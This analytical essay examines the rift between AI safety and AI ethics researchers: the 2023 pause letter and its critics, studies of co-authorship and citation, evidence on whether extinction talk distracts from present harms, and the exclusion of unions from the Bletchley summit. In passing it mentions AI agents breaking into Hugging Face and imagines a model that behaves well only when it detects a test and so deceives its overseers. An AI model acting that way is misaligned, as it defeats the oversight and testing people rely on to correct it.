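The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) makes a stronger argument than its critics allowed. The institute pointed out that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their developers, could understand or reliably control. OpenAI had written that outside review and limits on computing power might become important "at some point", and the institute replied that the point had come. It wanted companies to spend a six-month pause writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and it wanted governments to impose the pause if companies refused.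 It did not ask for an end to AI research. It also called for ordinary regulation, including a public AI authority, liability for harm and watermarks for synthetic media.

On March 31, Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), which Gebru founded after leaving Google over a paper the four had written. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had warned about the harms of ever larger language models and about people mistaking fluent text for understanding.

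They now argued that the harms of AI come from what people and companies do with it. They said talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builder to the machine. By this argument, if a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, the company that released it should be held responsible, and describing the chatbot as a mind beyond anyone's control gives the company an excuse. The four wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as workers traumatized by filtering the output of these systems and artists whose work companies had taken. They objected to the idea that society needs time to "adapt" because it treats the companies' plans as something no one can change.

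The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted watermarking and liability for developers, and the four explicitly endorsed the institute's statement that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But the four described the letter unfairly in places. They wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media, though the institute had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and had proposed watermarks. They were right that the letter ignored exploited workers and data taken without consent.

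They also complained that the institute had called eugenics only "potentially catastrophic". The institute had listed eugenics in a footnote, among practices that society had rightly halted. The wording was clumsy, but it is hard to read as a defense of eugenics.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) appeared the same day and addressed both hype and present harms. The staff conceded that they might be wrong to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at almost any task, but thought the consequences too large to ignore if they were right. They called discrimination, misinformation and damage to labor "deeply concerning" and listed measures against such harms that the institute had supported, including the EU AI Act. This answers the charge that they didn't care about these harms, but it doesn't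 fully answer the complaint about priorities, because the institute had used unusual worldwide attention to ask for a pause in training future systems.

The four authors called powerful digital minds "imaginary", a description that has aged badly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company Mitchell had joined after Google. But people can worry about agents that break into computers without believing in digital minds, and the authors' demand that builders answer for the damage applies well to this case.

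### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

Gebru went further in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, which asked why anyone wants to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their answer. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap, and several look forward to technology remaking humanity or spreading it through space. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the prejudices of eugenics survive in the movement to build AGI, and that the promise of utopia helps its followers excuse the harm they do.

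Gebru and Torres's best argument is about testing and doesn't depend on this history. Engineers and medical researchers test a product against a defined use. They can load a bridge with more traffic than it will ever carry, or try a drug on patients with the disease it treats. A system that is supposed to do anything has no defined use, so nobody can write a complete test for it, and outsiders cannot check a company's promise of "safe AGI". Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for specific tasks.

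Many safety advocates would agree with most of that. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 134,000 people have signed it. This complicates the historical argument, which groups people racing to build AGI with people trying to stop them.

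Safety researchers have two further replies. One is that whether a machine could escape human control doesn't depend on who first worried about it or what else they believed. The other is that safety researchers don't share one philosophy. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who study the relationship between the two fields, say the belief that all safety researchers are committed longtermists is one of the oversimplified stories that persist when the fields don't engage with each other. Gebru and Torres still have a point about power. The same few donors and movements supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, and critics are entitled to ask what those people believe. But it is hard to organize joint work with people after tracing their ideas to eugenics.

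### Lazar and Nelson's "AI safety on whose terms?"

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a less hostile criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They complained that leading companies were advertising investments in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on the most general AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research agenda attracting this money could not answer the important questions. They thought only a "sociotechnical" approach could, meaning one that studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it.

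Suppose a welfare agency tells a model that follows instructions perfectly to find grounds for stopping payments, and thousands of people lose money they are owed. More research on making models follow instructions wouldn't help them, because the fault lies in who gives the instructions and who can appeal. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that safety engineers have long considered both technology and the people and institutions around it. After a plane crash, for example, investigators examine training and management as well as the engine.

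A safety advocate can accept all of this and still think it incomplete. If a model learns to behave well only when it detects a test, the welfare agency's oversight board will be fooled along with everyone else, and detecting this takes technical work. Engineers also complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" give them little to implement. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the scoping argument. The complaint is fair for some recommendations, but less so for disclosing training data, which a company could start doing immediately.

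Of the three critiques, Lazar and Nelson's led to the most cooperation. In November 2023 Lazar helped organize a two-day meeting of safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability and transparency (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Curtis, Iyer and colleagues later found significant overlap in what the different camps wanted from AI and proposed shared research topics in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025). The group included Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and Luke Thorburn, who had co-written the 2023 paper against "binary thinking".

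The dispute is also about what "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the idea that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research, and notes that many safety organizations define their goal mainly as avoiding future catastrophe. Under the broader definition, an audit of hiring software is safety work. Adopting that definition would end some slights against ethics researchers, but it wouldn't increase the budget, and they might lose their separate claim to funds once their work was called safety. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* expresses that suspicion. Published weeks after the US and British governments announced safety programs in late 2023, it describes AI safety as a well-funded, well-connected community more than a concept.

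### Who got the credit

The pause letter is the clearest case of misplaced credit. In its first footnote, the institute cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had argued against attributing anything like human intelligence to such systems. A citation implies that the cited work supports the sentence it is attached to, even if its author doesn't endorse the whole document. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. Bender called some of the letter's claims unhinged.

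The complaint about the press centers on Geoffrey Hinton. When he left Google in May 2023 and warned that AI might take over, newspapers around the world reported his warning as that of a founder of the field. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google more than two years earlier after raising concerns about the same kind of model. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who runs the messaging service Signal, complained that Hinton had not supported them when his support would have mattered. Asked about such colleagues on CNN, Hinton said their concerns were less existentially serious than machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He later told *Rolling Stone* that he still considered a takeover the more serious threat, but that bias and discrimination were already happening and needed urgent action.

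His ranking follows from his beliefs, since anyone who thinks a takeover is reasonably likely will consider it worse than discrimination. But he had been asked about people who had taken a professional risk, and he could have credited them without changing his mind about extinction. The press did give them some attention. TIME profiled Gebru in its list of influential people in AI and described her work on the badly paid workers behind AI systems. But her side's complaint was about the agenda, and being on a list is a smaller reward than setting it.

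Invitations to work together have been inconsistent. According to the Future of Life Institute's FAQ, its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI organizations. The institute did not name any of the four researchers whose paper the letter cites first. If consulted, they might have suggested a paragraph on exploited workers, or at least asked for their paper to be left out. Stanford's organizers did better eight months later by holding an event specifically to bring different groups together.

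Money is harder to compare. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. This explains why critics read the letter as a rich man's project, though Musk's money, like Moskovitz's, might not otherwise have gone to ethics research. The cuts that Lazar and Nelson described are better evidence of a loss to ethics research, because people working on present harms lost their positions. But companies made those cuts, and nothing suggests that safety researchers asked for them.

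### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure the division between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, nine on machine learning or language processing in general and three on ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They kept papers that used at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from that field's list. Only 609 papers, fewer than one in ten, used keywords from both lists.

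In a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1% of links joined people in the same field. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers' links and 68.2% for ethics researchers' links. The combined share is higher because a link between the two fields counts only once in it, but counts against each field when they are measured separately.

These three numbers are exactly consistent if every author counted belongs to only one field. But 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists, and it is unclear how Roytburg and Miller counted them. If they left these authors out, they excluded the people most likely to work across the two fields. If they assigned each author to the nearer field, some "same-field" collaborations involve people who work in both. Either way, 83.1% probably overstates the separation.

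The best-known finding comes from Roytburg and Miller, who write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers. This claim needs caution because their results are about authors rather than papers. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each safety researcher with each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of those chains.

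Nearly all of this concentration comes from the ordinary structure of academic networks, in which a few prolific people have most of the connections. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, the top 5% still accounted for 86.4% of the links between the fields. The actual division between the fields adds less than two percentage points to that share.

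Another of their tests finds a real but modest gap between the fields. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is, on average, slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Within seven steps, the gap between the fields almost disappears.

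Co-authorship data don't show whether people read each other, argue at conferences or change their minds. If a safety researcher reworks her experiment after reading an ethics paper, the network doesn't record it. People also write papers with colleagues from their own department, and two fields can work separately without hostility. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, journals and online forums, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Their safety keywords include ordinary reliability problems, so many of the "safety" authors may never think about extinction. The study does support the claim that people in the two fields seldom write papers together.

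### Four ways to treat another field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what AI safety and AI ethics researchers write about each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review of peer-reviewed safety papers had found that much of the work deals with practical problems in current systems, which makes the stereotype of safety as science fiction hard to defend. The 3,555 papers in the new study consist of 1,775 ethics papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from the 2025 review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

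They distinguish four modes of engagement. To sort the papers, they had a language model score each one from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not get.

| Mode | What researchers do | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
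| Disengagement | Don't deal with the other field's positions | 3,373 | 96% | 95% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Acknowledge both sets of concerns but pursue them separately | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Work on a shared problem and state the remaining disagreements openly | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The 95.4% figure overstates disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as refusing to deal with the dispute, but their scoring can't distinguish researchers who refuse from those who have no reason to bring up AI ethics, such as someone proving a theorem about noisy images. The scores for the rare modes are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model at first. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

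Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers and safety researchers wrote 6. About 40% of safety papers mention the ethics field, while 25% of ethics papers mention safety. In these papers, safety researchers were more polite and paid more attention to the other field, though most of their mentions were superficial and their field's greater funding may have made politeness easier. The study doesn't settle who behaved worse overall, because it leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where dismissive safety advocates would be more likely to express their views. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe insults from both sides, with ethics people attributing bad intentions to the founders of AI safety and safety people calling ethics researchers "AI capability deniers" whose work isn't technical.

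The study's most useful result is a list of problems that both fields already work on. Both want to know why a model produced a given output. Ethics researchers think a rejected applicant deserves an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers want to monitor and control what the model does. Both distrust benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to. They also study data transparency, malicious use, and ways to teach a system human values, though ethics researchers also ask whose values those are.

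Some of these problems need both fields because one field's remedy can harm the people the other is trying to protect. For example, methods that reduce toxic language have made models more biased against marginalized groups. A safety team that filters abuse without consulting an ethics researcher may therefore damage the model in ways the team never measures. Mathematicians have also proved that making a model both private and robust is harder than making it either one alone. Yet the cooperation has mostly concerned values and governance rather than engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness against attack, a topic in a fifth of the disengaged papers.

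### What researchers told interviewers

Co-authorship and citation data don't show why AI safety and AI ethics researchers stay apart. To find out, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from the combined field and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). They recruited mostly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which set out to bring the fields together.

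Participants appreciated the conference but felt that it still belonged more to safety than to ethics. One academic with more than ten years' experience said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another said that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are two opinions from one event, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably already interested in research with human subjects. But both had attended a conference meant to include them, so they were unlikely to be hostile to it.

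Money also affects which kind of research gets done. One participant lost a grant and had to abandon a roughly $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another said a purely computational paper cost under $1,000. Ethics researchers more often study affected people through interviews or fieldwork, so a community that rewards fast, cheap benchmarks unintentionally disadvantages them. Prestige also puts them at a disadvantage. A theoretical researcher said they feared colleagues would dismiss studies with human subjects as "woman" research.

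When Bo and colleagues asked about four scenarios in the survey, people from different disciplines surprisingly agreed, for the most part, on how serious each one was, and the group as a whole rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks. Safety and ethics researchers in general probably disagree more about uncontrollable AI than the respondents did, because an ethics researcher who finds extinction absurd is unlikely to attend a conference where half the talks concern it. The result suggests that the people who do attend disagree less about the danger than about what counts as evidence of it. Technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than social researchers did, and they collaborated least outside their own discipline.

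### Where they have worked together

The most ambitious joint venture is IASEAI, which holds an annual conference and publishes its proceedings. Roytburg and Miller published their study there in July 2026, although they had pointed out that the conference's call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Separate tracks are closer to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call coexistence than to what they call bridging. Still, researchers from either side can publish at the conference without claiming to belong to the other.

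The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned and Bengio led, went further in combining the subjects. Its January 2025 edition covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control alongside bias, privacy and the labor market. The contributors included Hinton, Nelson and Deborah Raji. Raji has argued that much deployed AI doesn't work, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat her paper on the subject as an example of confrontation. Roytburg and Miller wrote that the report largely neglected bias and fairness. The report does have a section on bias, though an ethics researcher could reasonably answer that this doesn't make bias a priority.

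Political cooperation began before the dispute. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute backed a statement on the EU AI Act by European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. The statement dealt largely with bias, discrimination and fairness. The institute's Brussels staff also coordinated with other technology groups and found most of them receptive. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the institute published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organization that had started out campaigning against biased algorithms. They asked for three US policies to address both current and future harms. In 2026 the institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration with a much broader set of partners. The institute has thus done more than most safety groups to campaign against present harms, which ethics researchers had accused it of ignoring. Much of this work received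 far less publicity than the pause letter.

### Which norms did they keep?

Of the five norms, safety advocates did worst on early consultation in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute cited ethics researchers, apparently without consulting them. They have since done better at Stanford and in the 2025 research agenda, where people outside the safety camp helped choose the questions.

Safety advocates did a poor job of crediting ethics researchers. The institute cited them in support of a claim they rejected, and its FAQ thanked "many scholars" without naming any. Hinton had an easy opportunity to acknowledge colleagues who had spoken out before him, but didn't. Safety researchers do mention the ethics field more often than ethics researchers mention safety, but passing mentions give little credit.

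Both sides described each other unfairly, and in formal texts the ethics side did so more often. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors misdescribed parts of the pause letter, and the TESCREAL critique treats opponents of AGI as part of the movement to build it. The institute's FAQ contains no insults to its critics. The evidence against safety advocates is thinner and includes gloating at ethics researchers in 2023 and talk of "capability deniers".

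No one has documented either research camp blocking the other's aims. The institute supported rules against discrimination and bias, and the ethics researchers endorsed watermarking even while criticizing the letter that proposed it.

There is hardly any evidence that safety advocates accepted checks on their own influence. They asked for outside audits of AI companies but gave no ethics researcher the power to overrule a safety group. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI might have been the place to start such checks, but in 2026 people there were still complaining about who had the money.

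## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The most common complaint about extinction warnings is that they distract people from the harms AI already causes. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) count it among the three most popular arguments against worrying about existential risk. They found that people with little else in common make this argument, including Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta.

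Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) argues that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on one thing. On this view, each headline about extinction reduces the attention given to present harms. This assumes that the attention would otherwise have gone to present harms, which critics rarely state. Someone who reads an article about rogue AI might otherwise have read one about welfare algorithms, or one about sport. If warnings about extinction make people more interested in AI generally, both subjects can gain attention.

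Noema names regulators, the public and AI researchers as the people at risk of distraction. It helps to separate four versions of the claim, because some could be true and others false:

- **The public:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **Journalists:** editors run stories about extinction in place of stories about present harms.
- **Research funders:** donors and agencies move money from present harms to existential risk.
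- **Lawmakers:** legislators spend their limited time on future AI and leave current AI alone.

### The public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risk, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that any difference between groups would come from the subject rather than the writing style.

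Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each. In Study 2, they rated how likely each was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses (69 across the three studies), and some would look significant by chance.

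| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
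| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should fall. The only fall was in Study 2, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the 0.05 significance cutoff after adjustment. In the larger Study 3, this rating rose slightly, and the margin of error implied by the study's figures makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The evidence is therefore mostly against distraction, and Hoes and Gilardi could not reproduce the one result that suggested it.

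Hoes was cautious about the finding, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Some safety advocates were less careful. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

That goes too far, because the experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. Participants could rate every danger nine out of ten without giving anything up, but a foundation officer who funds one of two proposals has to turn the other away. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

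The control group is also a problem because it read nothing. When an editor drops a story about biased hiring software to run one about extinction, readers see the second story instead of the first. To measure how much attention present harms lose this way, a study would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms.

Talk of extinction may also draw less public attention than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They found that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

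### Journalists

Research on press coverage includes a large count of stories but no experiment. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize and classify the harms in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0%, nearly twice the share for existential risk.

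These figures suggest that extinction did not fill the news. But environmental damage from AI's use of energy and water appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, and extinction got almost four times as much coverage. This doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the gap, since environmental damage also got less coverage than every other category that Allaham and colleagues compared.

The count is a limited test of distraction. It gives a single share for a period of nearly three years, so it cannot show whether stories about bias became rarer after the warnings of spring 2023. It also counts a front-page story and a short item equally. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. GPT-4o was a mediocre classifier overall, and they kept only the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of the cases that human coders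 identified.

### Research funders

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. Much of their evidence on money and attention comes from Erich Grunewald, who in 2023 collected five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of ethics advocates, grants to ethics organizations, and a comparison with environmentalism. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, and Grunewald disclosed that his work was closer to the safety camp. Both men had reason to welcome the result, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

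Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the wave of extinction coverage. It gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms but set no timetable.

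This rules out a sudden collapse in funding, which some critics may have feared, but little else. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so awards made in August 2023 may reflect decisions from before the pause letter. Grunewald's list also shows no renewal of the $1 million that MacArthur gave DAIR for two years in 2021, so it is unclear whether DAIR's income from the two foundations grew. The grants that matter most to the critics' claim are those that were never made, and a list of awards does not include them.

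The search data have a similar weakness. Grunewald estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for other AI topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and interest in Emily Bender by 0.4, while interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

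He admitted that the model was inaccurate because it assumes that the hidden influences on each search topic are unrelated, when a lawsuit or a new product could easily affect several topics at once. He also found that ethics advocates gained followers faster during the extinction coverage, but the release of ChatGPT had already increased interest in everyone who talked about AI.

Swoboda and colleagues use that last point against the critics. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. But if ChatGPT could have caused the boom without extinction talk, it could also have caused the rise in attention to AI ethics, and that rise might have been larger without the extinction warnings.

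More recent work has not filled the gap. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction among individuals, but still treats the effects on funding, expertise, regulatory attention and institutions' agendas as open questions.

### Lawmakers

The early evidence on lawmakers consists of examples. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of extinction warnings, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues add that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. These cases show that politicians can act on present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much politicians would have done without that talk.

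A student on an AI safety course went further in a companion piece to Grunewald's analysis, arguing that alarm about existential risk had helped efforts to regulate current AI. The main example was a group of members of the European Parliament who doubted the pause letter's claims about extinction but wrote their own version of it, which possibly sped up the EU AI Act. The Act was already under discussion in 2021, so the letter can't have started it. The student also surveyed 82 people and found that those asked about AI safety first were more supportive of policies against AI bias. The sample was tiny, but the result is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's. One reader objected that the two agendas can still conflict, because safety advocates who want only a few companies to build advanced AI, to prevent a race, would create the concentration of power that ethics researchers fear.

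In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analyzed the reports of all 18 US state AI committees that had published one. No report discussed the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although 48% of the research papers they used for comparison did. Eleven of the 18 reports discussed unfair discrimination, and half discussed systems that work worse for some groups than others. Only three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

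If lawmakers were preoccupied with extinction, these reports should show some sign of it. The committees instead emphasized the benefits of AI, which they discussed in more depth than the risks in nearly every sector. In agriculture they mentioned no risks. Ethics researchers who want more attention from state committees may be losing it to promises of growth.

Committee reports are not laws, and safety advocates may have put more effort into Washington and international meetings. Congress could also neglect present harms for reasons other than distraction. A lawmaker who understands algorithmic discrimination could still trade away a state's protection against it in a deal like the Great American AI Act.

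### Invitations, money and liability

The critics' best reply to surveys of the public is that attention is diverted in official forums rather than among the public. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe a "visibility gap" in forums such as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's talks on AI. The 167 papers they reviewed show that plenty of research on present harms was available to officials. But they did not measure how much time officials gave to each subject, so they have not shown that the gap exists.

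Their complaint about who gets invited has firmer support. Migineishvili and colleagues found that state committees praised inclusive governance but heard mostly from industry and government. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry. None of the 18 reports took up the danger of AI pursuing its own goals, so something other than talk of extinction must explain why labor and community groups were scarce. Company money and contacts are the obvious candidates.

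The critics also argue that AI companies gain from the warnings. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that the specter of all-powerful AI "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", a claim that Price (2024) quotes and disputes in *Big bang, low bar*. An essay in Undark suggests that companies point to a hypothetical threat because doing so costs them much less than dealing with the harms their products cause now. Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their dangers, and that a company that frightens the public invites regulation. Their point is fair for regulation in general, but a company can welcome rules for systems it has not built yet while fighting liability for the product it sells today.

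The philosopher Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to set existential risk aside. By that standard, even proof that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from algorithmic bias would not show that it had drawn away too much. Ethics researchers who think the risk is negligible would disagree, and counting headlines or grants would not settle the question.

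It is easier to find out whether talk of extinction diverts funding and invitations from work on present harms. To check funding, researchers would need records of the major donors' grants from before 2023 to the present, the applications those donors rejected, and the budgets that any new safety grants came from. To check invitations, they could compare witness lists at hearings before and after the spring of 2023 and see whether ethics researchers and unions lost places to safety advocates or to companies.

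The charge about liability would take the most work to test. Suppose a state considers a bill that makes developers pay when their hiring software discriminates. If company lobbyists urge lawmakers to wait for a national law on catastrophic risk, and lawmakers drop the bill for that reason, that supports the critics' charge. If the lobbyists talk only about costs and competition with China, talk of extinction had little to do with the bill's failure.

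## Have safety advocates worked with labor unions and civil society?

Unions and civil society groups made the complaint about invitations most publicly in Britain. On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that focused on the dangers of the most capable models. Two days before it opened, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, released an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The TUC coordinated the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaign on data and digital rights, and more than 100 organizations and individuals signed it.

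### The Bletchley letter

The signers told Sunak that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities AI affects most. Their examples were people fired by an algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police using discredited methods to predict crime. They called existential risks remote and speculative, and objected that the corporations building AI systems were also trying to shape the rules.

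They wanted the people most exposed to AI's harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at Bletchley and in the work that followed, but did not ask Sunak to cancel the summit. They also argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. A safety advocate could agree where the remedy is liability or incident reporting, but might doubt that dealing with present harms would help much with a model that deceives its testers.

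According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, the letter's signers included the AFL-CIO, which represents 12.5 million American workers, and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers worldwide. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology companies, also signed. The letter brought together labor, ethics and open-source groups, the three that safety advocates have most often treated as competitors.

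Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had announced earlier in October that only 100 people would attend because the venue was small. The signers called the involvement of civil society groups "selective and limited", which implies that some were included. Sunak defended the choice of subject in a speech on October 26, saying that people need not lose sleep over existential risk at the moment, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialized.

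Neither explanation answers the complaint. A small venue limits attendance, but someone still has to choose who attends. Sunak explained why catastrophic risk should be discussed, but unions that have bargained over safety in dangerous industries might have contributed to that discussion.

Safety advocates' share of the blame is less clear. The government ran the summit, and the letter accuses companies and officials but names no safety organization. However, Sunak had adopted the safety camp's description of the problem, and safety advocates gained from a meeting that left out most of organized labor. They could have shown good faith by asking him to invite a few union officials, even if that meant giving up some of their own places.

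### Early interest in unions

Safety advocates were discussing unions at around the same time, but mostly ones that had yet to be formed. Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed organizing the employees of AI companies. *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, whose writer disclaimed any expertise, argued that regulation is often ineffective while a unionized workforce has leverage over its employer. *Unions for AI safety?* argued that a union with members at several companies could bargain with all of them at once, so it could demand a slowdown without giving the lead to whichever company refused. The post suggested that the safety community found or nurture such a union and help "embed a longtermist culture of safety" in it.

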